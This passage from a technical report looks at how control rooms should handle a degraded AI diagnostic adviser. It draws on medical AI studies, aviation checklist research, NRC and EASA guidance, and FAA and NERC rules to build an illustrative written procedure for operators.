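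For these reasons, 0.70 is better as a warning sign than as a switch-off limit. A plant could find its own threshold by having crews diagnose recorded faults on a simulator, first without the adviser and then with versions that are wrong increasingly often. The plant should look at the slowest crews as well as the average because, as in the 30-minute example, some crews can miss the deadline even when the average time is good.

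Research on AI advice in medicine also shows that a bad aid can be worse than none. Stein cites a randomised study in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Compared with working unaided, their diagnostic accuracy was 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points higher with accurate AI and 11.3 points lower with systematically biased AI. If these effects held when clinicians saw a mix of the two, the AI would do net harm once the biased version handled more than about 20 to 28 per cent of cases. This is not a direct test of the 0.70 threshold, because even the accurate AI made mistakes.

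In another experiment that Stein cites, researchers tested a system for reading heart traces that they had deliberately made inaccurate. Trainee doctors who used it were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent without it.

A good aid can help a great deal, so switching one off too readily also does harm. In a randomised trial that Stein cites, doctors assessed a chest-pain scenario rather than real patients. With help from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, their accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent when the scenario featured one patient group and from 63 to 80 per cent when it featured another. Newer models may be more accurate, which would make them more useful but also make users more tempted to follow them when they degrade.

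Control-room studies of wrong AI advice are rarer. Ung (2025) examined AI diagnosis tools for operators facing alarm floods, including what happens to trust, workload and situation awareness when the AI fails. Ung used a purpose-built simulator based on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a widely used model of a chemical plant. This study is the closest match to the diagnostic adviser. A plant that wanted its own threshold could run similar tests with its crews.

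### How quickly reliance changes

People rely less on an aid when it gets worse, but *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* notes that they may keep depending on it even after its reliability drops below the threshold, when they would do better to ignore it. The third row of the sensitivity table covers this case, in which the operator keeps the old weights.

This is partly because people can respond only to a decline they can see. *Trust in automation. Part II* describes two experiments in which operators controlled a simulated process. Their trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. If the adviser gets worse without any visible sign, it will seem as competent as before, and the crew will trust it just as much.

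Even an operator who reasons perfectly from experience would be slow to notice a moderate decline. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the adviser's accuracy has fallen from 94 to 80 per cent. Each confirmed wrong ranking multiplies the odds of a decline by 0.20 ÷ 0.06, or about 3.3, and each correct one multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.85. Two wrong rankings in a row raise the probability to 37 per cent, and a third raises it to 66 per cent. But after one wrong ranking and seven right ones, the probability is almost back to 5 per cent. Long runs of correct rankings are common even at 80 per cent accuracy, so the evidence builds up slowly.

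A crew that works one shift in four or five sees only some of the cases, which makes this slower still. The plant can speed it up by pooling confirmed cases from all shifts and telling crews the current figure. It can also tell them about known problems, such as a drifting sensor, before wrong rankings accumulate.

People can over-rely on automated advice even after being told that the system is imperfect. Stein cites a systematic review that found this in many fields. In several clinical studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of consultations after seeing the system's advice. Those clinicians had already formed their own judgement, so asking operators to diagnose before they look at the system's ranking will at best reduce the problem.

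The type of failure probably matters too. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested how people respond to the first failure after a long run of correct advice. They compared incorrect advice, which people may follow, with missing advice, which people may not notice because they have stopped checking. A crew with a degraded adviser faces a similar comparison when deciding whether to leave possibly wrong advice on the screen or remove it. If the crew removes the advice openly, operators know that it is missing and that they have to look for themselves.

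### Whether explanations help

If the adviser showed the reasons for its ranking, operators might be able to judge each case without knowing the adviser's overall accuracy. For example, a crew that already suspected the level sensor could discount a ranking explained as "leak ranked first because the tank level is falling" but still use one based on temperatures.

The medical evidence on explanations is discouraging. In the study of clinicians in 13 states, biased AI reduced accuracy to 11.3 points below the unaided level without explanations and 9.1 points below it with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations may work better in a control room, where operators can check a stated reason against a gauge. But an explanation can correctly describe why the model gave its advice even when that reason is wrong about the plant. The adviser did rank the leak first because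 of a falling level, but the level was not actually falling.

Nuclear specialists reached a similar view through discussion. The intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs a project called RegLab, in which regulators, operators and technology developers work through a hypothetical use of new technology. The first round concerned an AI that monitors plant data in real time and flags anomalies, which is close to what the diagnostic adviser does. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* (2026) summarises the results. Participants considered explainable AI essential for justifying safety, but not sufficient where the safety implications are high. They wanted the AI to give quantifiable justifications that others can audit, and regarded defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, as the foundation.

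These are the considered opinions of people who would have to approve or use such systems, not measurements of operator performance. They are still consistent with the arithmetic, because an independent reading gives the operator new information about the plant, whereas an explanation shows how the adviser reached its answer. Participants also stressed the quality of the data behind the AI, and an explanation cannot make up for a faulty sensor that nobody suspects.

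Software could provide one of the layers by restricting the AI when the risk is high. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control-room assistant with a "safety gate" that combines the operator's estimated mental load with a calculated risk of human error. If the risk exceeds a set limit, the system restricts its own actions and requires human approval.

This could spare a busy crew from having to choose a restricted mode during a disturbance. But the gate responds to the risk of operator error, not to signs that the AI is degraded. Its assessment also starts from a neural network's diagnosis of the initial event, based on 33 plant readings. If a sensor fault caused the network to misdiagnose the event, the gate could assess the wrong situation. A gate meant to protect operators from a degraded AI would need separate evidence of the AI's condition.

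### Whether to leave the advice on the screen

The NRC's guidance seems to support both stopping and continuing to use a degraded system. It raises the question of whether operators should stop using a graphic display once they detect an instrument failure, but it also describes unvalidated data as potentially helpful to trained users. It doesn't explain how to reconcile the two.

Part of the conflict disappears because the two cases differ. An unvalidated reading is merely unchecked and may be the only one the crew has, while the question about suspending a display concerns an instrument that operators already know has failed.

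An operator can ignore one bad gauge and keep using the others, but on the graphic display that combined 35 readings into a curve, one failed sensor spoiled the whole curve. The adviser's ranking also combines readings, but unlike the curve, it looks the same whether its inputs are good or bad. So it makes sense to keep the individual readings on the screen with their quality labels, and to withdraw the ranking if a sensor it depends on has failed and nobody has tested how it performs without that sensor.

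The Halden study offers some evidence on how operators cope when bad readings stay in view (Nystad et al., 2019; Kaarstad and Nystad, 2019; summarised by the NRC). Two professional crews each completed five scenarios on a pressurised-water reactor simulator. In one, all the instruments worked. In the other four, indications were missing or incorrect during accidents such as a steam generator tube rupture, with medium degradation in two scenarios and high degradation in two. The researchers used questionnaires, assessments of crew performance and interviews.

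Crews that did not notice the degradation had difficulty forming an overall picture of the accident. Operators lost more trust after incorrect readings than after missing ones, which is reasonable but becomes a problem if they then start to doubt displays that are working. Two crews are too few to show whether incorrect readings also led to worse decisions than missing ones, and the study did not involve AI advice. Within those limits, it supports removing information known to be wrong.

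Keeping advice on the screen while telling operators not to act on it is the least attractive of the five choices during a disturbance, because the advice may still influence them. In simulator research that Stein cites, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert did so when they got one in the simulator. Technicians who need the adviser's output to find the fault can view it on a screen outside the control room.

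On Air France flight 447, a display stayed in view after the crew should have switched it off. In June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disengaged, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

The final report by the French accident investigators also covers the flight directors, an assistive system that displays bars showing the pilot how to pitch and bank. The procedure for unreliable airspeed called for the crew to switch the flight directors off, but they stayed on. The bars disappeared and then returned, giving the pilots guidance that switching the flight directors off would have removed.

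This alone doesn't establish that the pilots followed the bars. Stein cautions against reducing the accident to over-reliance on automation, since the crew's understanding of the situation and its manual flying also played a part. But the sequence shows a weakness in relying on operators to switch off a degraded aid. In the first moments of a disturbance, they have more urgent things to do, and an aid that has gone blank doesn't look as if it still needs switching off. If it comes back by itself, operators can take that as a sign that it is working again.

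*Degradation and Recovery* proposes that an AI system should switch automatically to a reduced state when it detects a failure and switch back when it recovers. The first switch would relieve the crew of a task at a bad moment. Switching back automatically is riskier, because the system may do so when a signal comes back within range but is still wrong. For the diagnostic adviser, it would be safer for the software to hide the ranking automatically when a sensor fails its checks, show the reason on the screen, and keep the ranking hidden until a person restores it.

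## What the written procedure should contain

A crew in the middle of an alarm burst can't work out whether a degraded adviser is still worth using. Engineers have to decide that beforehand and write the decision on a page that the crew can follow in a hurry.

The NRC suggests a procedure that describes the response to various failures, but neither of its two guidelines on the subject in NUREG-0700 lists the procedure's parts. Under guideline 14.4-1, backup systems should be available when interfaces or control systems fail. Under guideline 14.4-2, the displays should help operators find the steps for recovering the system or, if they can't recover it, for using the backup. Most of the parts come from aviation's rules for flying with broken equipment, which are more detailed.

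### From failure to instruction

*NUREG-0711, Rev. 3*, which NRC staff use to review human factors programmes, puts procedure development after task analysis and interface design. The procedure writer should therefore get most of the content from that earlier work.

Writing the procedure starts with a failure analysis, in which engineers list how each component can fail and what each failure does to the system. According to the NRC, designers don't routinely extend this analysis to what operators see and do. Under Guideline B.5.4, they should, and they should include partial degradation as well as complete failure. A modern plant has too many displays to analyse them all, so engineers can concentrate on those that operators need for important actions.

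The NRC's study of a feedwater controller shows why the extension is useful. These are three of the 22 failures it examined:

| Failure | Effect on control | What operators can see | What operators must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve controller wrongly signals that it is in manual mode | Automatic control of the valve stops | Messages on two computer displays, but no alarm | Control the valve from the same controller |
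| The valve controller loses power | A second controller takes over in manual mode | A message on the second controller, but no alarm | Control the valve from the second controller |
| The signal that should report a failed main computer sticks at "healthy" | None for now | Nothing | Nothing for now |

The first two failures both end automatic control, but operators have to take over at a different controller for each. An instruction to "take manual control" would leave them to find out which controller still works. The stuck signal requires no action from the crew, although the NRC warns that hidden failures like this can have serious consequences when something else fails later. A periodic test by maintenance staff would address it better than a step in the crew's procedure.

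Engineers then determine which alarms and information operators need to notice each failure, and whether they need a backup. Guideline B.5.2 then covers a task analysis of managing the degradation and switching to the backup, followed by the compensatory actions and the procedures that support them.

The NRC's example for the task analysis is the loss of a computer-based procedure system, after which the crew changes to paper. Each job that the software did points to something the crew will need:

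| What the software did | What the crew needs after the loss |
|---|---|
| Kept the place in the procedure | A record of the last completed step that doesn't depend on the software |
| Tracked earlier instructions that still apply | A written list of them and someone to watch them |
| Retrieved readings and assessed their quality | The name of the right panel instrument beside each paper step |
| Worked out the logic of each step | Conditions written out in full, and a person free to read them |

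The procedure for losing the system should tell operators where to resume the procedure they were following, for example at the last step they can confirm from the state of the plant. If the screens go dark at step 14, the crew may not know whether anyone has completed it. Repeating the step could be harmless, or it could stop a pump that someone has just started.

This is also the NRC's only example of the "piecemeal" backups it has criticised. A plant that copied it would have a plan for losing its on-screen procedures but perhaps none for losing its alarm filter or adviser. The NRC wants a systematic approach that covers every degradation important to operators.

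### Entry conditions and immediate actions

Entry conditions can describe a symptom, such as a ranking that fails to appear, or name a fault, such as a broken data link. If they name a fault, operators have to diagnose the AI system before they can find the right procedure.

Pilots have had this problem with emergency checklists. In *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian (2014) compared 11 handbooks from seven North American airlines, each containing between 162 and 383 checklists. Only two handbooks had a checklist named for an aircraft rolling or turning without a command. With several of the others, pilots had to work out the cause before they could identify the right checklist.

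Entry by symptom also has a drawback, because one symptom can have several causes. The first steps must therefore be safe for all of them. Hiding a doubtful ranking is safe whatever the cause if the crew can work by hand. Restarting the adviser's server may not be, because other displays might depend on it.

Because a silent failure has no symptom in the control room, a technician who finds seven wrong rankings in a batch of 50 must be able to start the procedure with a phone call. Procedures for other equipment should also mention when the AI system uses that equipment, as the process plant's adviser does with the level sensor. Airline checklists do not always include such cross-references. Burian identified 15 checklists for alerts related to fuel leaks on two aircraft types, and in eight of them, at least one airline's version mentioned a possible leak while another's did not.

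Immediate actions are the few steps that can't wait until someone has found the page. The number of steps that pilots must perform from memory ranged from 1 to 87 across airline handbooks. Of the 239 steps that Burian coded, 12 per cent were conditions, waiting times, notes or explanations rather than actions.

Those seem the worst things to leave to memory. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) reports that stress reduces how much people can hold in mind and for how long, but affects well-practised movements much less. The paper found no definitive research on which steps pilots should memorise, though several airlines and some manufacturers were reducing the number. For the adviser, operators probably need to memorise only one action, pressing the button that hides the ranking.

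### Who decides, and what remains allowed

The procedure should name, by role, the person who decides and a deputy. Aviation splits this decision between the company and the crew. EASA's *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014) covers master minimum equipment lists, which set out which equipment may be out of order on a given type of aircraft and under what conditions. Each airline writes its own list, which must be at least as strict as the master. Even when the list permits a flight, the crew must agree to fly the aircraft in its current condition.

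A similar rule at the process plant would let management permit operation without the adviser and let the shift supervisor refuse. The supervisor might know that two of the operators on shift have never diagnosed a fault by hand.

The procedure should then list each permitted and forbidden use. "Use with caution" would leave the crew to decide how to restrict the system. Under EASA's stricter definitions, an item is inoperative if it doesn't do its job or doesn't consistently work within its approved limits, so there is no separate category for a partly working item. If the list specifies that an item "is not used", crews must not use it in normal operation. A placard beside the control reminds them and alerts the next crew, who may not have heard about the fault.

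One of EASA's rules would suit an AI adviser badly. When the list requires an item to be operative, the crew may assume without checking that it is, unless someone has reported or knows of a problem. That is reasonable for equipment that fails visibly. For an adviser that can fail silently, the plant also needs the start-of-shift test with a recorded alarm burst.

### Backup and compensatory measures

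If the backup is a paper binder, the procedure must state where it is, and someone must keep it complete. One Airbus A320 handbook in Burian's comparison left out the checklists that appeared only on the aircraft's screens, so pilots could not use the book on its own for study or review. A crew that lost those screens would have no paper copy of the checklists. Similarly, operators at the process plant could not open a backup file stored on the adviser's own server if that server failed.

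The backup must also work when many people need it at once. Burian gives the example of text messages between air traffic controllers and pilots. If one aircraft loses the link, its crew can talk to the controller by radio. If the equipment on the ground fails, every aircraft in the area may need the radio, and voice might quickly become unworkable. Similarly, a vendor's outage could disable the advisers at several plants at once, and their crews would all phone the same specialist.

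Each compensatory measure should replace something specific that the crew has lost, which an instruction to be more vigilant does not do. Without the adviser, the crew could lose minutes in a disturbance catching up on trends, so someone could record the main trends every half hour. A third operator takes on the extra work of diagnosing by hand. A lower feed rate gives the crew more time.

### How long the outage may last

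Compensatory measures wear people out, and another failure may occur while they are in place. The procedure therefore needs to set an allowed outage time and specify what happens when it runs out.

Each entry in a minimum equipment list includes a repair deadline. One of EASA's specimen entries covers an item of which one is installed and none is required for departure, so the aircraft may leave with it inoperative if there is a placard and an operating procedure. The item is in repair category C. According to the aviation software company Aviatize, category B allows three days for repair, C ten and D 120, not counting the day of discovery, while each category A entry states its own limit. If a crew found the specimen item broken on a Monday, the airline would have until the end of Thursday of the following week to repair it.

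Airlines must also consider how several broken items interact and affect the crew's workload, because the master list can't cover every combination. Any item related to airworthiness or operating rules that is missing from the list must be working. A plant could adopt the same default for AI tools, so that crews must not operate without a tool or improvise around it unless someone has written an entry for it.

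A nuclear plant's technical specifications are a legally binding part of its licence. They set out which equipment must work and what the plant must do, and how quickly, if it fails. A 2006 report to the NRC describes a shutdown of Unit 2 at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, which the specifications required because the core protection calculators were inoperable. These computers are part of the reactor's protection system, so the case shows how binding rules work, but its limit isn't a suitable model for a system that only advises operators.

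For the diagnostic adviser, engineers could start with a simple estimate:

added risk = bursts per day × days without the adviser × (failure rate by hand − failure rate with the adviser)

Suppose, using invented rates, that an alarm burst occurs once a week. Crews fail to stop the pressure rise in time in 5 per cent of bursts when working by hand and in 1 per cent when using the adviser. A three-day outage then adds 1/7 × 3 × 0.04, or about 1.7 percentage points, to the chance of a failure, and a ten-day outage adds about 5.7 points. If management accepts an increase of no more than 2 points per outage, the longest acceptable outage is three and a half days.

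The estimate depends on failure rates that few plants have measured. It also treats each outage separately, so an adviser that fails every month needs a yearly limit as well. A limit that starts at discovery ignores the time the failure went unnoticed. If technicians find that the adviser has been ranking causes wrongly for six weeks, they should review what crews did on its advice.

Whatever the limit, it must agree with the plant's other documents. Burian and colleagues describe a flight crew who got an alert while taxiing out. The crew's checklist classed it as a maintenance matter with no consequences for the flight. The minimum equipment list prohibited take-off with that alert, but the crew discovered this only once they were in the air.

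### Communication, records and exit

When a crew stops using the adviser, everyone who might rely on it has to know, including technicians and the next shift. The crew also needs to leave a record for whoever investigates the fault.

*A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (Park, McComb and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful template. In its prototype, a language model proposes actions in a simulated nuclear plant and software accepts or rejects them. Each record contains the time, the procedure step, the proposed action, the result of the check, any reason for rejection, and the plant's state before the action and, if it was accepted, after it. The log also stores the model's stated reasoning, but Park and colleagues don't treat that as a true account of how it chose the action.

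An adviser's log could hold similar data: the time, the model version, the sensor readings, the ranking and what the crew did. Software should save this automatically, because an operator in an alarm burst has no time to write it down. The crew would add only what the software can't record, such as which reading made them doubt the ranking. They need to write this on paper in case the log stops along with the adviser.

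The exit conditions state who may end the procedure and what checks must come first. Without them, operators could stop following the procedure simply because the ranking reappears on the screen.

### Length and wording

Burian and colleagues reviewed 107 reports that flight crews had filed about emergencies and abnormal situations. The reviewers classed 22 of these as textbook cases, usually a single failure that crews had practised and had a good checklist for. Crews and others handled 19 of the 22 well, but only 6 of the other 85. People file such reports voluntarily, mostly after something has gone wrong, so the numbers don't measure how often pilots cope. But they suggest that operators need a written procedure least for an outage with no complications.

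Adding more cases makes the procedure longer. In aviation, a longer checklist leaves the crew less time to fly the aircraft, but a short one may omit consequences that they will forget under stress. A hydraulic failure in cruise, for example, can affect the flaps and brakes at landing. Burian and colleagues knew of no standard for the right balance. *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation* (Burian, 2006) reports that developers generally rely on system requirements, precedent and their own judgement.

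The order of steps can matter more than their number. In Burian's 2014 comparison, some checklists for the failure of both engines had many items on restarting them, but no early instruction to prepare for a landing if time was short. Three fuel-leak checklists put the instruction to divert to the nearest suitable airport in the middle or near the end. The writers seem to have assumed that pilots would have time to reach the later items. The remedy is an "opt-out gate", an item that directs the crew to a more urgent task when a stated condition is met.

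Stress also narrows attention and makes mental arithmetic harder, so an operator should write down the clock time of a deadline at the start instead of repeatedly working out the minutes left. Compound conditions, such as "if A exists and B happens", are harder to judge correctly. Burian also noticed that readers sometimes missed a condition near the top of a continuation page, which is a good reason to keep the procedure to one page.

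The written procedure should use the same words as the screen. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, studied 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants. They report that interface problems contributed to 42.6 per cent of the events, and that the odds of departing from the procedure were 2.35 times as high when such a problem was present.

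Both figures need caution. No whole number of events out of 59 gives 42.6 per cent. With so few events, a 95 per cent confidence interval around 2.35 would run from about 0.85 to 6.5 at its narrowest, so the difference could be due to chance. In the simulator tasks, confusion about meaning accounted for 27.3 per cent of the errors that the interface caused. Matching the procedure's wording to the interface takes almost no effort, so a plant needn't wait for better numbers. If the button reads "Suspend output", the procedure should use those words and not "hide the ranking".

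### A page for the diagnostic adviser

The following procedure applies these points to the process plant. All its numbers are illustrative.

> **DIAGNOSTIC ADVISER: NO RANKING, OR A RANKING YOU DOUBT**
>
> **Start here if** the ranking is missing, frozen or hidden; it takes more than 1 minute to appear after an alarm burst begins; the start-of-shift test fails; the top cause does not fit another reading; or a technician tells you to.
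>
> **From memory,** press HIDE RANKING and say "Adviser off."
>
> If an alarm burst is in progress, go to A. If the plant is steady and there is no ranking, go to B. If the plant is steady and you doubt the ranking, go to C.
>
> **A. Alarm burst, no ranking or doubtful ranking**
>
> 1. Write the time of the first alarm: \_\_\_\_ Add 15 minutes to get your deadline: \_\_\_\_
> 2. If fewer than three people are in the control room, CUT FEED TO HALF now.
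> 3. Operator 1 runs the plant. Operator 2 diagnoses from the alarm list, the trends and the red binder. The shift supervisor watches the deadline and keeps the place in the binder.
> 4. Before you act on a cause, confirm it with two readings from different sensors.
> 5. If you have no confirmed cause at the deadline, CUT FEED TO HALF. If it is already at half, SHUT DOWN. The shift supervisor decides and needs no permission. If the supervisor is absent, Operator 1 decides.
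> 6. Do not restart the adviser. If the ranking returns, hide it.
> 7. When the plant is steady, go to D.
>
> **B. Plant steady, no ranking**
>
> 8. Call the technician. Agree on a time before anyone restarts anything. Go to D.
>
> **C. Plant steady, doubtful ranking**
>
> 9. Treat an abnormal plant reading as real until another sensor shows that it is wrong. If the plant is not steady, go to A.
> 10. Tell the technician which reading did not fit. Go to D.
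>
> **D. Until the adviser returns to service**
>
> 11. Hang the DO NOT USE sign on the adviser. You may use its procedure search. Do not use its ranking, its confidence figure or its procedure link, even to confirm your own diagnosis.
> 12. Keep the red binder and three people in the control room. If you cannot, CUT FEED TO HALF.
> 13. Every 30 minutes, write down the ten trends listed in the binder.
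> 14. Log the time, what you saw, what you did and who decided. Tell the next shift in person.
> 15. After 72 hours, CUT FEED TO HALF until the adviser returns.
> 16. The shift supervisor ends this procedure after the technician signs the return-to-service checks.

The procedure has separate branches because a step that is right in one situation can do harm in another. Burian and colleagues cite a smoke checklist for pilots that included turning off certain fans. On the ground, one of those fans provided the main cooling for the equipment, so turning it off led to overheating. Similarly, a technician can restart the adviser on a quiet shift after asking the crew, but nobody should restart it during an alarm burst.

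Branch A contains no step for repairing the adviser. Burian, Barshi and Dismukes observed in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (2003), a talk to the process control industry, that emergency procedures generally focus on aircraft systems rather than the situation as a whole. An operator facing a pressure rise needs to control the pressure, and can do that without knowing why the ranking disappeared.

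The 15-minute deadline comes from the earlier time budget. If the first alarm sounds four minutes after the fault and cutting the feed takes five minutes, a crew that starts cutting it at the deadline finishes by minute 24, six minutes before the pressure limit. A crew that confirms the cause just before the deadline needs three minutes to decide and six to act, so it finishes at minute 28. The out-of-practice crew that would have needed 38 minutes reaches the deadline first and cuts the feed. Engineers would still have to show that cutting the feed this late delays the pressure limit long enough.

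### A fault the page did not foresee

Procedure writers can't list every fault, and their assumptions about the crew may be wrong too. Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* drew on interviews with pilots, simulator observations and the checklists themselves, and found that many of the expectations built into checklists don't match real emergencies. Writers can find such assumptions with little effort by walking through a fault that the procedure doesn't cover.

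Suppose a process upset overloads the data server that feeds both the adviser and the trend displays, much as an upset once overloaded the control computer at a chemical plant. No ranking appears, so the crew says "Adviser off" and goes to branch A. Nobody notices that the trends froze shortly after the fault began. They still show a falling level and a rising temperature, which looks like a leaking heat exchanger. Operator 2 has two readings from different sensors, as step 4 requires, so the crew closes the wrong valve.

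The sensors are different, but their readings pass through the same server. The deadline doesn't help either, because the crew believes it has confirmed the cause. The page protects a crew much better when it knows it hasn't found the cause than when it has settled on the wrong one. If the frozen trends had only puzzled the operators, step 5 would have worked, and they would have cut the feed without learning what was wrong with the displays.

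One fix is to require a reading from a gauge that doesn't use the server. If an operator needs four minutes to walk to the gauge and back, a 12-minute diagnosis takes 16 minutes and misses the deadline. The crew would then cut the feed almost every time, unless a fourth person went to the gauge at the first alarm or the plant installed a separately wired gauge in the control room.

Another fix is to tell the crew to cut the feed if the plant doesn't respond as expected, but on the usual figures, a crew that diagnoses by hand would finish two minutes too late. It finishes acting at minute 25. If it waits two minutes for a response and then takes five to cut the feed, it finishes at minute 32.

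The calculation supports cutting the feed at the start of branch A, before any diagnosis. The crew would finish the cut at minute 9, so the pressure would not reach its limit until minute 60. The crew could then close the wrong valve at minute 30, notice by minute 32 and start again with a gauge in the field. The second attempt would take 25 minutes, including the walk, and end at minute 57. The plant would lose some production whenever the adviser failed during an alarm burst, but this should be rare enough to accept.

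Even this version relies on the feed valve. If the command to the valve goes through the overloaded server, the crew may press the button and see nothing happen. The plant would need a separately wired switch or a valve that someone can close by hand, and the page would have to include its location.

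## Procedures in use in air traffic control, power grids and hospitals

Air traffic controllers, grid operators and hospital staff have written procedures for software failures. Nearly all of that software is conventional, so the procedures contain little about trained models. They are fairly detailed about what to do when a system stops, but vary much more in how they treat one that keeps running on bad data.

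### Air traffic control

Controllers who handle cruising traffic over the United States use the En Route Decision Support Tool (EDST). It predicts each aircraft's path from its flight plan, tracked position, performance and the forecast winds. Its conflict probe alerts the controller when two predicted paths come too close. Controllers can also use the tool to try out a new route or altitude before approving it. Its electronic list of flights has largely replaced the paper strips they used to write on.

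The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out controllers' duties in *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* of Order JO 7110.65. The current edition took effect on 9 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). A companion order for managers, JO 7210.3, covers planned outages, unplanned outages and degraded conditions separately in *Section 6. En Route Decision Support Tool (EDST)*.

The control centre schedules planned outages for periods of light traffic. The operations manager must have at least two hours' notice and must warn neighbouring centres at least one hour ahead. At least 20 minutes before the tool is switched off, supervisors make sure controllers are posting paper strips again.

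In an unplanned outage, controllers don't get those 20 minutes. They must still go back to paper strips unless a local directive permits something else. Each centre needs a checklist of who does what. The order sets no deadline for having the strips in place. If posting and checking one strip took 20 seconds, a controller with 15 aircraft would need five minutes.

Flight progress strips hold the current data on each flight and the clearances the controller has given. The FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control* requires controllers to use standard hand-printed characters and never erase or overwrite an entry. They cross out an old altitude with an X, which presumably lets a colleague see what has changed.

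Controllers also have to find conflicts without the probe. The 2014 edition of the managers' order, *Facility Operation and Administration*, required every centre to have a plan for switching between automated and manual working. The plan had to name the person who decides to switch and give each position a checklist of duties, including its part in detecting and resolving conflicts. Where possible, the checklist had to list the duties in the order people would perform them.

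### Partial use of the conflict probe

The FAA allows controllers to keep using a degraded EDST. If current wind forecasts are missing, they continue to use the conflict probe and trial plans while recognising that the results may be affected. They treat the alerts the same way if the tool loses its connection to a neighbouring centre. If radar or flight data fail, controllers may use the electronic flight data only to keep track of the situation while the centre changes to other automation or to procedures that don't need radar.

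If a forecast is missing and the actual wind along an aircraft's path differs by 20 knots from the wind the tool assumes, the predicted position 20 minutes ahead will be wrong by 20 × 20/60, or about 6.7 nautical miles. Controllers normally keep cruising aircraft five miles apart on radar, so an error of that size could hide a conflict or create a false one. Three minutes ahead, the error is only one mile, so a controller could still make good use of near-term alerts and be more sceptical of distant ones, but the order leaves that judgement to the individual.

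This permissive rule is easier to defend because controllers use the tool for planning. Even when it is working normally, they are not allowed to substitute a predicted position for the radar track or use the tool's graphic display to separate aircraft. A bad prediction can therefore waste effort or delay a response, but controllers still have the radar to catch it. The diagnostic adviser at the process plant has no such limit on its normal use unless management writes one.

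The paragraph on degraded conditions is mostly about passing on a warning. When a fault in other equipment may affect the alerts, the National Operations Manager tells the centre's operations manager, who tells the supervisors, who make sure every team knows. The same people pass on the news when the fault has been corrected. This is better than leaving each controller to discover the problem. But the paragraph only covers faults that somebody has already found, not what happens when a controller is the first to notice odd alerts. It also doesn't add any compensatory measure, such as a second controller to look for missed conflicts.

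Alerts can also become less reliable even when all the equipment works. Some centres do not require controllers to enter temporary altitudes, which leaves the probe with outdated information. The FAA requires those centres to tell controllers in the affected and adjacent areas that the alerts may be misleading. Operators of an AI adviser may need a similar notice when management changes a working practice that the model depends on.

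### Stricter rules over the ocean

Controllers of oceanic traffic use another system, Advanced Technologies and Oceanic Procedures (ATOP), which also has a conflict probe. They have much less discretion over it. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014) told them to assume that the probe's separation calculations were accurate. They could override a predicted conflict only in listed cases, such as when they had already resolved it, another sector had taken control, or they were applying a separation rule that the probe didn't support.

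The 2014 rules did cover one kind of degradation, corrupted data for a single flight. The probe might then no longer monitor that aircraft correctly, so the controller had to correct the flight plan and use other tools, such as range and bearing or the calculated time of passing, until the probe worked for that flight again. The probe stayed in use for all other flights.

A strict rule against overriding helps prevent controllers from dismissing a real warning as a software error, but it is less suitable for a silent failure. A controller who suspected the calculation was wrong had no listed ground for overriding it, apart from any exceptions in the local directives. The same paragraph told controllers to use the most accurate information available, which might have given them some room to override, though that would be difficult to argue during a conflict.

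A later defect in ATOP led to a partial withdrawal. According to an FAA notice, *Decision Support Tools* (2025), the problem arose when controllers allowed aircraft to leave their route to avoid bad weather. It affected aircraft on intersecting courses or routes with turns, when controllers separated them using a particular distance-based rule for aircraft that navigate precisely. The FAA changed the system to prohibit these weather clearances under that rule, but controllers could keep using the rest of ATOP.

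The FAA later restored this use with a new weather deviation tool, under a notice effective from 21 February 2025. The tool adds extra distance to the required separation and shows a pink advisory when the controller needs to look more closely before approving a deviation. The FAA had blocked the unsafe use in software instead of asking controllers to be careful. Both steps were possible because engineers could describe exactly when the defect mattered. They might not be able to do this for a trained model whose errors follow no such simple boundary.

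The FAA's *Chapter 6. En Route Operations and Services* requires a checklist of actions and roles for both outages and degraded operation of ATOP, but it requires an EDST checklist only for unplanned outages. The difference makes sense if oceanic controllers rely on ATOP for separation itself, but a checklist could also help when EDST, a planning tool, produces misleading alerts.

Controllers also have a warning called conflict alert, and the rules for silencing it depend on how much is being silenced. Under the FAA's *Section 13. Automation*, a controller may suppress an alert between two specific aircraft, which indicates that the controller has dealt with the conflict or will do so. Suppressing an alert at another controller's position requires coordination. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Procedures*, only the facility manager may switch off the display of these alerts for specified sectors.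 The process plant could divide authority similarly, letting an operator reject one ranking but allowing only a manager to disable the adviser for a whole class of faults.

### The 30-minute assessment on the power grid

The grid standards specify the task and leave the choice of tool open. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for transmission companies and the regional coordinators above them. Requirement R13 of its *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001) requires each transmission company to ensure that someone performs a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes.

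The assessment covers the grid as it is now and as it would be after a contingency, such as the loss of a line or generator. The state estimator and a contingency analysis program, which simulates possible losses, normally do most of the calculation. But *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) points out that the assessment itself is a human judgement based on their results. The paper is from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance with the standards. If the programs stop, the company must still make an assessment every half hour.

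NERC's *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017) describes ways to meet this duty in five operating states. The guidance is optional and refers to an earlier version of TOP-001, but the 30-minute requirement has the same wording in both versions.

| Measurements | Analysis software | How operators can complete the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Producing solutions | Watch alarms for the present state and use contingency analysis for possible losses |
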